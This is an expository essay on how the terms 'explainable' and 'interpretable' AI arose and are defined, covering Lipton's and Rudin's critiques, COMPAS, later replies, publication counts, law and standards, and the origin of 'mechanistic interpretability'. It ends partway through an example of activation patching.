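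Other official documents from these years used a mixture of terms. Carvalho and colleagues mention a 2017 statement by American computer scientists that included "explainability" among its seven principles, and a 2018 European Commission paper that called for research on it. Britain's Royal Society preferred "interpretability and transparency" in 2017. Among companies, Google recommended practices for interpretability, while FICO sold an "xAI Toolkit".

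### Surveys with XAI in the title

Adadi and Berrada called their 2018 paper "A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)", and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues began their title with the same name the following year. The second survey covers about 400 contributions, including models that people can read without added explanation. Many of the people who built those models had never called their work XAI, but a student who learned the subject from the survey would probably search for "XAI" and later use it as a keyword.

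Some surveys used other names. Carvalho and colleagues called theirs *Machine Learning Interpretability*, with "XAI" as a keyword. Molnar and colleagues preferred "interpretable machine learning" and mentioned in a footnote that people sometimes say "explainable AI". Authors also choose titles they expect readers to search for, so the surveys' titles are partly a result of the name's popularity as well as a cause of it.

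### Which workshops said "interpretable"?

Workshop names are a useful record because organizers had to choose one word or the other. The table adds two events to the list by Carvalho and colleagues and extends the IJCAI series to 2019, when IJCAI's call for papers (2019) again listed Aha as an organizer.

| Years | Event | Conference or field |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning | NIPS, ICML, KDD and others |
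| 2016–2018 | Human Interpretability in Machine Learning | ICML |
| 2016 | Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems | NIPS |
| 2017 | Interpretable Machine Learning | NIPS |
| 2017 | Explainability of Learning Machines | IJCNN, on neural networks |
| 2017 | Explainable Computational Intelligence | Fuzzy systems and related methods |
| 2017–2019 | Explainable Artificial Intelligence | IJCAI |
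| 2018 | Understanding and Interpreting Machine Learning in Medical Image Computing Applications | Medical imaging |
| 2018 | Advances on Explainable Artificial Intelligence | IPMU, on uncertainty and fuzzy logic |
| 2018 | Interpretable & Reasonable Deep Learning and its Applications | Coordinated with the IJCAI workshop |
| 2018–2019 | Explainable Artificial Intelligence | CD-MAKE, on machine learning and knowledge extraction |
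| 2018–2019 | Explainable Smart Systems | User interfaces |
| 2018–2019 | Explainable AI Planning | ICAPS, on automated planning |
| 2019 | Network Interpretability for Deep Learning | AAAI |
| 2019 | Explainable AI | CVPR |
| 2019 | Interactive Natural Language Technology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence | Language generation |

The three events that belonged only to NIPS or ICML have "interpretable" or "interpretability" in their names, while the events at IJCAI and in planning and fuzzy systems have "explainable". Both events from 2016 use a form of "interpret". Every event in the table with a form of "explain" in its name began in 2017 or later, after DARPA's announcement.

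There are several exceptions. AAAI covers all of AI, as IJCAI does, but its 2019 workshop was about "interpretability". Many people at IJCNN and CVPR train neural networks, but the workshops there used "explainability" and "explainable". The deep-learning workshop that coordinated with IJCAI's in 2018 had "interpretable" in its name. The Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, for which FICO released its loan data, took place at NIPS in 2018.

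The split may be partly due to what people at these conferences study. Papers at NIPS and ICML usually study models learned from data, and statisticians had long used "interpretable" for models that people can read. Magazzeni (2018), in *IJCAI Workshop on Explainable AI (XAI-18)*, described a different interest in agents that work alongside people. One example was a delivery drone that explains to its remote operator when it will depart from its normal behaviour, perhaps to avoid leaving a fragile package somewhere unsafe. Even if people had written the drone's rules by hand and could read every one, the operator would still want to know why it had turned away. IJCAI had been publishing work on "explainable" programs of that kind since at least 1985.

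The same people also brought the name from one meeting to the next. Daniele Magazzeni, a planning researcher, presented "Explainable Planning" with Maria Fox and Derek Long at the first IJCAI workshop, and helped organize the next two. ICAPS held its own workshop on explainable planning in 2018, and Aha co-wrote a paper in the published programme (ICAPS, 2018).

Fuzzy-logic researchers already had an established word, "interpretability". But when Alonso, Castiello and Mencar published their measurement of the group's share of the literature in 2018, their title called the whole subject "the explainable artificial intelligence research field". Neither old habits nor subject matter can account for that choice, so it is some of the clearest evidence that researchers already doing the work were drawn to the new name.

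## What did the critics object to in the words?

As these terms spread, Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. Rudin objected to the word "explanation" because she thought most of what researchers called explanations did not describe what the model was doing.

### A word with no agreed meaning

Lipton started from the common claim that linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, are easier to interpret than neural networks. People often preferred linear models for this reason. Lipton had already questioned the claim in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a post on the data-science website KDnuggets. In the 2016 paper, he considered two explanations for why so few authors defined "interpretability": either everyone agreed on its meaning and nobody had written it down, or it had no clear meaning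 and claims about it only sounded scientific. After reading the literature, he concluded that it had no clear meaning.

Some authors wanted interpretability so that they could trust a model, while others wanted to find causes, predict how the model would cope with new conditions, give useful information to a human decision-maker, or check that decisions were fair. Even "trust" could mean several things. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, good test results are enough and the model doesn't need to be interpretable. It could also mean confidence that the model makes mistakes only where people would too, so handing over control wouldn't make results worse. Or it could just mean feeling comfortable with the model.

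The methods differed as much as the reasons. Lipton divided them into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model. His three forms of transparency were *simulatability* (a person can work through the whole calculation), *decomposability* (every part has a meaning) and *algorithmic transparency* (people understand the training procedure). Post-hoc explanations included written reasons, pictures of what a network had learned, accounts of single decisions, and similar past cases.

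By these definitions, a black box can be interpretable. For example, a manager has none of the three forms of transparency, because nobody can follow the calculations in the manager's brain, but can still give reasons for hiring someone. Those reasons may be untrue. Lipton mentions admissions decisions that officials attributed to leadership or originality when the real cause was racial or gender discrimination, and warns that an algorithm trained to give satisfying explanations could mislead people in the same way.

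So whether linear models are easier to interpret depends on what "interpretable" means. They have more algorithmic transparency, because their training provably reaches a single solution. But nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of features in a reasonable time. Linear models also often need features that experts have heavily processed to match a neural network's accuracy, and this processing makes each weight harder to explain. Neural networks can often start from raw data, and they learn representations that researchers can visualize or use to find similar cases.

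A small linear model can mislead too. Lipton points out that the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system as features. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people have had the vaccine. Among the old, 10% of the vaccinated and 15% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 2% and 3%. In total, 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people and 54 of the 1,000 unvaccinated people catch flu, so a model that uses only vaccination gives it a weight of +3 percentage points. If the model also includes age group, the weight becomes −3 points. Both models are easy to read, but the first seems to show that the vaccine causes flu.

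Lipton wanted authors to state which meaning of "interpretability" they had in mind and then show that their model or method satisfied it, but he did not ask anyone to give up the word.

### Does accuracy require a black box?

Rudin wanted people to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, instead of building black boxes and then adding a second model to explain them. She began by arguing against the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, because her advice would be poor if they predicted much worse.

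DARPA's 2016 announcement illustrated that belief with a graph of accuracy against explainability. Rudin objected that the graph wasn't based on any data and that neither axis had units. She also doubted that anyone could draw a fair version. It would make little sense, for instance, to compare a decision-tree program from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that readable models are less accurate.

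Rudin's own evidence came partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and in their own assumptions, and reprocessing the records. In the competition based on FICO's loan data, the organizers asked for a black box and an explanation of it, but Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well, and an additive model she had helped build won one of the prizes.

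She suggests why this might happen often. For many datasets, many different models are almost as accurate as the best one. Researchers call this collection the *Rashomon set*, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one simple model. This doesn't prove that a simple model exists for any particular dataset, and finding one may take a lot of computing.

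CORELS, the program behind Rudin's best-known example, looks for the list of rules $f$ that minimizes

$$\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. With 7,000 training cases, a fourth rule would have to correct at least 70 mistakes. So the method trades some accuracy for brevity. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, accept that very short models usually lose accuracy, but reply that interpretability is not the same as brevity and that a longer model can still make sense to the people who use it.

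The evidence is good for tables of meaningful facts, such as credit records. It is weaker for photographs, where Rudin relied on a few new networks that classify a bird by comparing its head or feathers with parts of training pictures. These were "approximately as accurate" as the networks they came from. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) notes that transparent models have sometimes struggled to match black boxes on complex tasks. Rudin claimed only that a trade-off isn't *necessary*, and her examples are enough to support that claim. But they don't show whether a hospital with a new problem will have to give up some accuracy, which it can find out only by trying to build a readable model.

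### Must an explanation be wrong?

The argument most directly about language concerns fidelity. Rudin writes that "Explanations must be wrong." Suppose the bank's short summary $g$ gives the same answer as its neural network $f$ for every possible applicant. The bank could then discard the network and use the summary. So if the bank needs the network, the summary must sometimes disagree with it.

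Craven and Shavlik's network with five inputs shows that the first step of Rudin's argument is correct. The three rules extracted from it have a fidelity of 1, so anyone who has them can do without the network. But the argument applies only to explanations that can replace the model, and many true statements about a model are too incomplete to do that. For example, Rudin reports that COMPAS, the risk score used in American courts, does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account. This is useful to a judge, although nobody could calculate a score from it. An incomplete explanation is wrong only if it is presented as complete or readers take it that way.

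Rudin adds that an explanation which agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. This goes a little too far in the bank's case, because the bank can compare the summary's answer with the network's for each applicant and withhold the explanation when they disagree. However, those 10% of applicants would still need a reason.

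The remaining 90% may have a less visible problem, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose the bank's network refuses 45 of 100 applicants because they have missed payments. Of these, 40 are among the 50 applicants who live on the north side of town, and 5 are among the 50 on the south side. An analyst who doesn't know how the network works summarizes it as "refuse applicants from the north side". This summary matches the network's decisions for 40 applicants in the north and 45 in the south, so its fidelity is 0.85. But the network was never given addresses, so changing an applicant's address to the other side of town would change only the summary's answer.

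Rudin considered this a more important misunderstanding than the missing 10%. Most people measure fidelity by comparing only the answers. To find out whether the reasons match, an analyst has to change one input at a time and see how the model's answer changes, or look inside the model.

Some explanations are faithful but leave out information people need. A *saliency map* highlights the regions of a picture that most affected a network's answer. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The maps show which regions mattered, but not why those regions would suggest a flute. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct answer, which makes it look more informative than it is.

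### COMPAS and the three-rule model

The COMPAS case involves most of these problems. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. As part of its analysis, ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, using race, age, criminal history and other facts. Race mattered in the formula even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that it mattered in COMPAS too.

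Rudin replied that this does not follow, because COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. If a score falls steeply with age until 30 and then levels off, for example, a linear formula will fit it badly and give many young people the wrong score. If one racial group in the data is younger on average, the formula can correct some of its errors by adding points for race, even if the original score never used race. COMPAS may therefore depend on race only through age and criminal history.

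She did not show that it does, because its formula is secret. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues still said it was unclear whether COMPAS depends on race. The objection also doesn't settle whether COMPAS is fair. Anyone can check whether its mistakes fall more heavily on one group by comparing scores with later arrests, without an explanation of how COMPAS works.

As an alternative, Rudin offered a model that CORELS had learned from the records of Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for

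- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The short model predicts no arrest for anyone who matches none of its rules. COMPAS can use more than 130 facts about a person, but the two models had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on the Broward data. Rudin describes the short model as using only age and the number of past crimes, though its first rule also uses sex.

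The number of facts matters because people type them in by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 entries is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. With three entries it is about 3%. Rudin cites cases where typing errors in COMPAS affected whether someone went free.

Anyone can also see that the short model makes questionable predictions. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 40-year-old with three prior offences, which a defence lawyer could object to immediately. Being readable doesn't make the model fair, but it lets people dispute specific points.

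COMPAS is nevertheless an odd example for an argument about neural networks. According to Rudin, experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and it is a black box only because it is secret. It is strong evidence against secret scores and against using 130 facts when three are enough, but weaker evidence about models that nobody can follow even when every number in them is public.

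### "Summaries of predictions"

Rudin said the terminology was easy to fix. She argued that researchers should call a model that approximates a black box a "summary of predictions", "summary statistics" or a "trend" rather than an "explanation". Calling ProPublica's formula a summary of how COMPAS scores vary with race and other facts would have been accurate, and would have given readers less reason to conclude that COMPAS used race.

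The new terms suit the bank's short list of rules, which summarizes the network's answers. They fit less well for a picture of what one layer of a network responds to, or for a similar past case that a doctor can compare with the present one, because neither summarizes predictions. Rudin was objecting to the most common kind of explanation and wasn't proposing a vocabulary for the whole field.

If everyone had followed the proposal, later reviewers using the same search as Nauta and colleagues would also have undercounted the field's papers. That search looked for three word stems, and a title such as "Summarizing the Predictions of Neural Networks" contains none of them.

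Rudin first presented the argument at a 2018 workshop called "Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning" and revised it for the 2019 journal article. Her own terms changed between a 2018 version and the final article.

| | 2018 version | 2019 article |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions" | "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions", followed by advice to build interpretable ones |
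| Name of the field | "comprehensibility" | "interpretability/explainability/comprehensibility/transparency" |
| What an explanation is | A separate model that copies most of the black box's behaviour | The same, but only as people most commonly use the word now |
| Effect of the new terms | "would not be misleading", though people might misunderstand them | "less misleading" |
| Companies that sell predictions | "would" find their profits obliterated | "could" find their profits obliterated |

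Between 2018 and 2019, Rudin dropped "please" from her title and added an instruction about what to do instead, which makes it sound sterner, but she made several claims in the text more cautious. The most revealing change is in the name of the field. In 2018 she still used "comprehensibility", the word that Michalski and Kodratoff had preferred. By 2019 she used four words, evidently to make sure that everyone knew which field she meant.

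### Replies about explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) agreed that explanations should reflect how a model reaches its answers, but wanted to apply the same test to models that people call inherently interpretable. They distinguished *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation seems to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it represents the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. In a courtroom, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will believe it.

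Jacovi and Goldberg use attention as their example of a premature claim of inherent interpretability. Attention is a part of many language models that gives each word a weight, and researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation of which words mattered. Others then trained models that made the same predictions with different attention weights, which cast doubt on that explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise".

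The warning hardly affects the three-rule model, since a reader can see the whole calculation. It matters more for the networks that compare pictures of birds. A reader can see that the network matched a bird's throat to the throat of a particular sparrow, and how much that match counted. But the network also learned its own measure of similarity, and the reader can't see why it rated the two throats as similar.

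Jacovi and Goldberg also examined the assumptions behind tests of faithfulness. A common one is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. High fidelity is evidence of faithfulness only if something like this is true, and the bank's summary based on addresses shows how the assumption can fail. They expect strict tests to find fault with almost every explanation, because any approximation loses information. So they propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks or kinds of input, instead of passing or failing it. On that view, Rudin's 10% is a reason to find out where the errors are, but doesn't necessarily justify rejecting the explanation.

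Philosophers have made a related reply. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers the claim that explanations "must be wrong" by noting that science often uses deliberate distortions, known as idealizations. Physicists, for example, learn a lot from calculations that leave out friction. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, likewise compares explanation methods to idealized scientific models. The comparison shows that a false model can give real understanding, but it works only if someone has checked what an explanation leaves out and can say where the gaps are. Physicists know that they have left out friction and roughly when it matters, while a loan applicant who gets a short list of reasons usually has no idea what is missing from it.

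There is also some evidence that imperfect explanations help. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also gave them saliency maps, because they could better tell when to overrule it. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues add that hospitals rely on doctors' explanations of their judgements, even though these too often don't match how the doctors reached those judgements.

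The same article reports studies in which explanations made teams of people and AI systems perform worse, and others in which empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. Better performance doesn't show that an explanation is true, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when its answer is right, and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked. So the radiologists' results support using saliency maps in that setting, but not calling them accounts of the network's reasoning.

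### Replies about interpretability

In *Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people should stop treating interpretability as the problem to solve. She agrees with Lipton that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. She also argues that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If there are other ways to achieve those goals, calling the problem "lack of interpretability" makes one possible solution look like the only one.

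Knowing how a model reached an answer may not help to justify it. A summary by Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with someone who, when asked for a reason, describes which neurons were firing. The description could be perfectly accurate and still give nobody a reason to accept the answer. *Justifiability and AI*, by critics who had earlier called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold", draws a similar distinction between the reason that moved someone to act and a reason that makes the action right.

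Krishnan's proposal works well for some questions. A bank that wants to know whether it refuses loans to women more often than to equally reliable men can compare the figures without examining its model. The proposal works less well when nobody knows what to look for, as with asthma in the pneumonia model. Pedeferri also quotes Krishnan's concession that the paper doesn't make a decisive case for abandoning these concepts.

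In *ML interpretability* (2024), Tim Räz tried to defend the word by studying simple models. He asks only how well a person can understand how a model's output depends on its inputs, not whether the model is true of the world. Linear models and small decision trees both do well on this test, but for different reasons. In a linear credit score, a missed payment adds the same amount of risk for everybody, so an applicant who understands its effect in one case understands it in all cases. In the bank's three-rule model, a second missed payment leads to refusal, while a third changes nothing. A reader who knows the effect in one case therefore knows little about the others, and has to see how the rules divide up all the applicants.

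A model can be both linear and a tree of this kind only if it gives everyone the same answer, so Räz doubts that any single mathematical property makes a model interpretable. He lists four things that generally make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single features, and more interaction between features. An additive model may have a complicated curve for every feature but no interactions, while a small tree has interactions but asks only simple yes-or-no questions. There is no obvious way to combine the four into one score.

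This supports Lipton's view that interpretability is several things, but Räz denies that the word is therefore ill-defined. "Proof" has a meaning even though mathematicians prove different statements by different methods. Räz also separates understanding a model from using it to understand the world. By that distinction, the flu model that adds 3 points for vaccination is interpretable, because the reader knows exactly what it does. The reader would go wrong only by treating the 3 points as a fact about vaccines.

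This reply answers part of Lipton's complaint by giving a clear sense in which a particular linear model or tree is interpretable. But authors who write "interpretable" in a title still have to say whether they mean that sense or another.

### Did XAI absorb an older field?

By 2021 Rudin had gone from criticizing single explanations to criticizing the name of the field. She and her colleagues wrote that people too often lump explaining a black box together with building a model that needs no explanation, under the "misleading term" XAI. They insisted that interpretable machine learning "is not a subset of XAI", and they left popular tools such as LIME and SHAP out of their survey because a readable model doesn't need them.

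Rudin and colleagues compare three estate agents. The first gives a price for a house and no reason. The second says the price depends on the roof and the backyard, which is the kind of information a saliency map might give. The third shows what similar houses sold for and how their roofs and backyards compare. Surveys of XAI tend to present the second and third as two ways of doing the same job. Rudin and colleagues think this encourages people to keep the black box and add an explanation without checking whether a readable model would predict just as well.

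The critics use history to support separating XAI from interpretable machine learning. In their account, XAI dates from about 2016 and grew out of methods that approximate a black box, including Craven and Shavlik's work from 1995, while interpretable machine learning goes back to expert systems in the 1950s and early decision trees. Some of this is doubtful. Van Lent's group was using the name XAI by 2004, and Rudin's own 2019 article traces expert systems to the 1970s. The two kinds of method are different, but the people and the words were not so clearly divided. The builders of expert systems also spoke of "explanation", while Craven and Shavlik spoke of "comprehensible models".

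The complaint that explainable AI absorbed existing work is more convincing. DARPA's programme and the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues both treated readable models as part of explainable AI. People who had spent years building such models, including Rudin, found their work listed as a branch of a field whose name they had not chosen.

The size of the older field depends on what counts as part of it. Rudin writes that papers on interpretable models often don't mention interpretability, even in the text. Her examples include a study of electrical activity in the brain and a model of how patients recover after prostate surgery. Even a full-text search would miss such papers. But she counts a model as interpretable if it obeys suitable constraints from its subject area, such as the laws of physics or a rule that risk never falls as some measurement rises. By that standard, the field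 includes a great deal of applied statistics, some of it by people who may never have thought they were working on interpretability.

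## Which words are used now, and did the criticism change them?

Many authors now distinguish interpretable models from explained black boxes, as Rudin wanted. But they disagree about which word goes with which meaning, and some drop the distinction soon after explaining it. Researchers in a fast-growing field call their work "mechanistic interpretability", although they study neural networks that Rudin would call uninterpretable.

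### Who adopted the distinction?

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ICML conference that Rudin co-wrote, gives one of the clearest recent statements of the distinction between XAI and interpretable models. It uses "XAI" only for post-hoc methods, and "interpretable" for models whose logic is explicit by design and small enough for people to follow. It recommends interpretable models wherever they are feasible, but adds that nobody knows how to build a large language model this way, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Rudin's earlier examples, such as arrest records and credit data, did not raise this difficulty.

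The distinction has also spread to authors with no connection to Rudin. A table in Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) puts "post-hoc explanations of models' decisions" under explainable AI and "transparent models by design" under interpretable AI. Their example of an interpretable model is a decision tree. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026), written for engineers who train fast models to imitate slow simulations, also separates "inherent interpretability" from "post-hoc explainability".

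Rudin's other proposal, to call these explanations "summaries of predictions", seems to have caught on much less. Even Rudin uses the term "post-hoc explanations" in her paper with Moshkovitz and others.

### Definitions that contradict each other

In their 2019 survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues called interpretability a passive characteristic of a model, meaning how much sense the model makes to a human observer. They called explainability an active characteristic, which covered anything a model does to clarify its inner workings. By these definitions, the bank's three loan rules are interpretable without further explanation, while its neural network has to produce something extra to clarify how it works. These definitions are fairly close to Rudin's usage.

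A 2021 report by David Broniatowski for NIST, the American standards agency, distinguished between the words differently, drawing on experimental psychology, particularly research on how people make sense of numbers. In the report, an explanation accurately describes the mechanism that led to an output, often so that someone can improve the algorithm. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. NIST kept this distinction in its 2023 framework for managing AI risks, which uses "explainability" for "how" a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for "why".

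Kowalska and Kwaśnicka match the same two questions to the opposite terms. They use "explainability" for understanding outputs, which answers "why?", and "interpretability" for understanding internal workings, which answers "how?".

Suppose the bank's network refuses a loan, and two employees write notes about it. An engineer writes that a certain unit in the second layer responded strongly to missed payments and pushed the score over the limit. A loan officer writes that people with this applicant's debts and income often fall behind, and that the bank has promised its regulator that it will lend less to them. Under NIST's definitions, the engineer's note is an explanation and the officer's is an interpretation. Under Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's, the engineer's note belongs to interpretability and the officer's is closer to explainability.

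In 2022, Mara Graziani and colleagues tried to unify the vocabulary of the technical and social sciences. They called an AI system interpretable if people can translate its working principles and outcomes into understandable language without affecting its validity. The bank's network could qualify if somebody translated it this way, so this definition includes systems that Rudin's excludes.

Some authors explain the difference between the two terms but don't keep to it. Fuseini Mumuni and Alhassan Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models*, describe an interpretable model as one whose structure makes clear how it makes predictions. Explainability, they write, is the ability to describe the reasons for a decision explicitly, for example as logical rules. They then say they will use the two terms "loosely and interchangeably",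 as is common in the literature. They use "inherent explainability" in the title but "inherent interpretability" in the section on interpretable models.

| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, 2019 | How far a model makes sense to an observer | What a model does to clarify its workings |
| NIST, 2021 and 2023 | What an output means to the user | The mechanism behind an output |
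| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025 | Understanding the internal workings | Understanding the outputs |
| Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025 | A way of predicting that is clear from the structure | Explicit descriptions of the reasons |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2026 | Models that people can follow by design | Post-hoc methods |

Mumuni and Mumuni also draw a graph of accuracy against interpretability, much like the DARPA graph that Rudin attacked, but they add that the graph applies to complex problems and that simple models are competitive on simpler ones.

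### Can a reader rely on the words?

Moshkovitz and her co-authors wanted to survey recent papers on explainability, so they had to find out how other people use the words. They collected papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024 whose abstracts contained "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" or "interpretable". They then used a language model to select the papers that were mainly about explaining machine-learning models, which left 617.

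They searched for two words beginning with "interpret", although by their own definitions these words should have led them to the wrong papers. They explain in a footnote that they included the words to improve recall, since many authors who analyse a model after training call their work interpretability. If they had followed their own definitions and left the words out, they would have missed part of the literature they were criticizing.

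Lipton's request that authors say what they mean has also had little visible effect. The language model found a formal definition of the goal of explainability in only 11% of the 617 papers, while 77% proposed a new method. When Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. The 11% figure probably understates how many papers explain their terms, because a paper can do so in ordinary prose without a formal definition. But it suggests that a reader who sees "interpretable" in an abstract still has to read further to learn what the word means there.

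The 617 papers are about 4% of those the three conferences published in the two years. Nauta and colleagues found a share of only about 1% for NeurIPS and ICML in 2020, but they searched only titles. Some of the difference must come from searching abstracts, so the two figures don't show that the topic's share quadrupled.

### Which word is more common?

Counts for 2024 and 2025 seem to contradict each other. In some, "explainable" is far more common than "interpretable", while in others "interpretable" is at least as common.

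| Database and year | Search | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science, 2024 | "explainable artificial intelligence" | 1,963 |
| Web of Science, 2024 | "interpretable artificial intelligence" | 64 |
| Web of Science, 2024 | "interpretable machine learning" | 960 |
| Scopus, 2025 | "machine learning" and "interpretable" | 8,097 |
| Scopus, 2025 | "machine learning" and "interpretability" | 7,767 |

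The Web of Science figures come from Kowalska and Kwaśnicka. In the first two, "explainable" is about 31 times as common as "interpretable", mainly because only "explainable artificial intelligence" is a fixed name. People who prefer "interpretable" usually put it before "machine learning", and in that phrase "explainable" is only about twice as common.

In 2018 "interpretable" was still the more common word. Web of Science had 22 publications with "explainable artificial intelligence" that year, and 33 with either "interpretable artificial intelligence" or "interpretable machine learning". By 2024 the number with the first phrase, which DARPA had popularized, had grown almost ninetyfold, while the number with either of the other two had grown about thirtyfold at most.

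The Scopus figures, from Palar and colleagues, include any paper with both terms anywhere in its title, abstract or keywords, even in different sentences. If an engineer used machine learning to predict the strength of concrete and remarked in the abstract that the results were interpretable, the paper would be counted even if the engineer didn't claim to work on interpretability. This is one reason the Scopus numbers are so much larger, though the database and the year are also different.

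The Scopus figure for "explainable" in 2025 is uncertain. Palar and colleagues write that "explainable" has been ahead of "interpretable" since 2022, which would put it above the 8,097 for "interpretable" in 2025. But they also write that the search with "interpretable" grew fastest and that "interpretability" followed closely with 7,767. Their list of searches includes "interpretable" and "explainable" but not "interpretability", so 7,767 may be the figure for "explainable", mislabeled. In that case, "interpretable" was slightly ahead. Repeating the search in Scopus could settle this.

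Whether "explainable" or "interpretable" appears more common depends on the phrase you look for. "Explainable AI" is clearly the more common name for a field. As an adjective in machine-learning papers, "interpretable" is also very common, and may be more common than "explainable".

These searches cannot show whether Rudin changed anyone's usage, because they count a paper that calls a short list of rules interpretable the same way as one that uses the word for a neural network with an explanation attached. Although Palar and colleagues separate the two ideas elsewhere, they take the 7,767 papers on "interpretability" as a sign of the momentum of "explainable" machine learning.

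### Law and standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both "interpret" and "explanation". Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organization that uses the system, such as the bank. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in some decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The Act classifies scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so both articles matter to the bank and its applicants.

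In these articles, the deployer interprets the model's output rather than the model itself, and the applicant receives an explanation. If the network gives an applicant a score of 0.7, the loan officer needs to know what 0.7 means, how reliable it is and when to disregard it. This use of "interpret" is much closer to NIST's than to Rudin's, and neither article requires a model that people can read.

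The bank still has some time. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

International standards tend to use "explainability" as the general term. ISO/IEC 22989, the basic AI vocabulary published in 2022, defines it as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A note adds that this should answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the system did the best thing. A 2020 technical report on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, defines explainability as how well people understand how a system came to a given result, and interpretability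 as how well they understand how the underlying technology works. This distinction matches Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's and is roughly the reverse of NIST's. A more specialized document from 2025, ISO/IEC TS 6254, has "explainability and interpretability" in its title.

Few practitioners seem to explain models in order to comply with the law. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and only three gave compliance with regulations as a main goal. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, and twenty wanted to increase trust. The sample was small and everyone in it had experience with these methods, so it can't represent everyone who uses AI, but it gives little support to the idea that regulation keeps the vocabulary in use.

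### Where "mechanistic interpretability" came from

Chris Olah, who had worked on visualizing what neural networks learn, coined "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term's first public use to a series of online articles that began in March 2020. They also quote Olah's later explanation for wanting a new name. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain, where he worked before OpenAI, distrusted saliency maps, and shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted people like this colleague to see that his work was different and give it a second look.

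Olah and Rudin were therefore reacting to some of the same methods. Rudin concluded that people should build models they can read. Olah wanted to keep the network and find out how its weights carry out a calculation. His group later compared this to trying to recover a program's source code from its compiled version, which is almost impossible to read.

The adjective "mechanistic" refers to causal mechanisms. To find one, researchers change something inside the network and see what happens to the output. A standard method, activation patching, would work like this on the bank's network, with invented numbers:

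1. The researchers run the network on an applicant who missed two payments. The risk score is 0.8, so the network refuses the loan. They record the value of every unit.
2. They change the two missed payments to none and run the network again. The score drops to 0.3.
3. They repeat the second run, but replace the value of one unit with its recorded value from the first run, and let the network finish the calculation.

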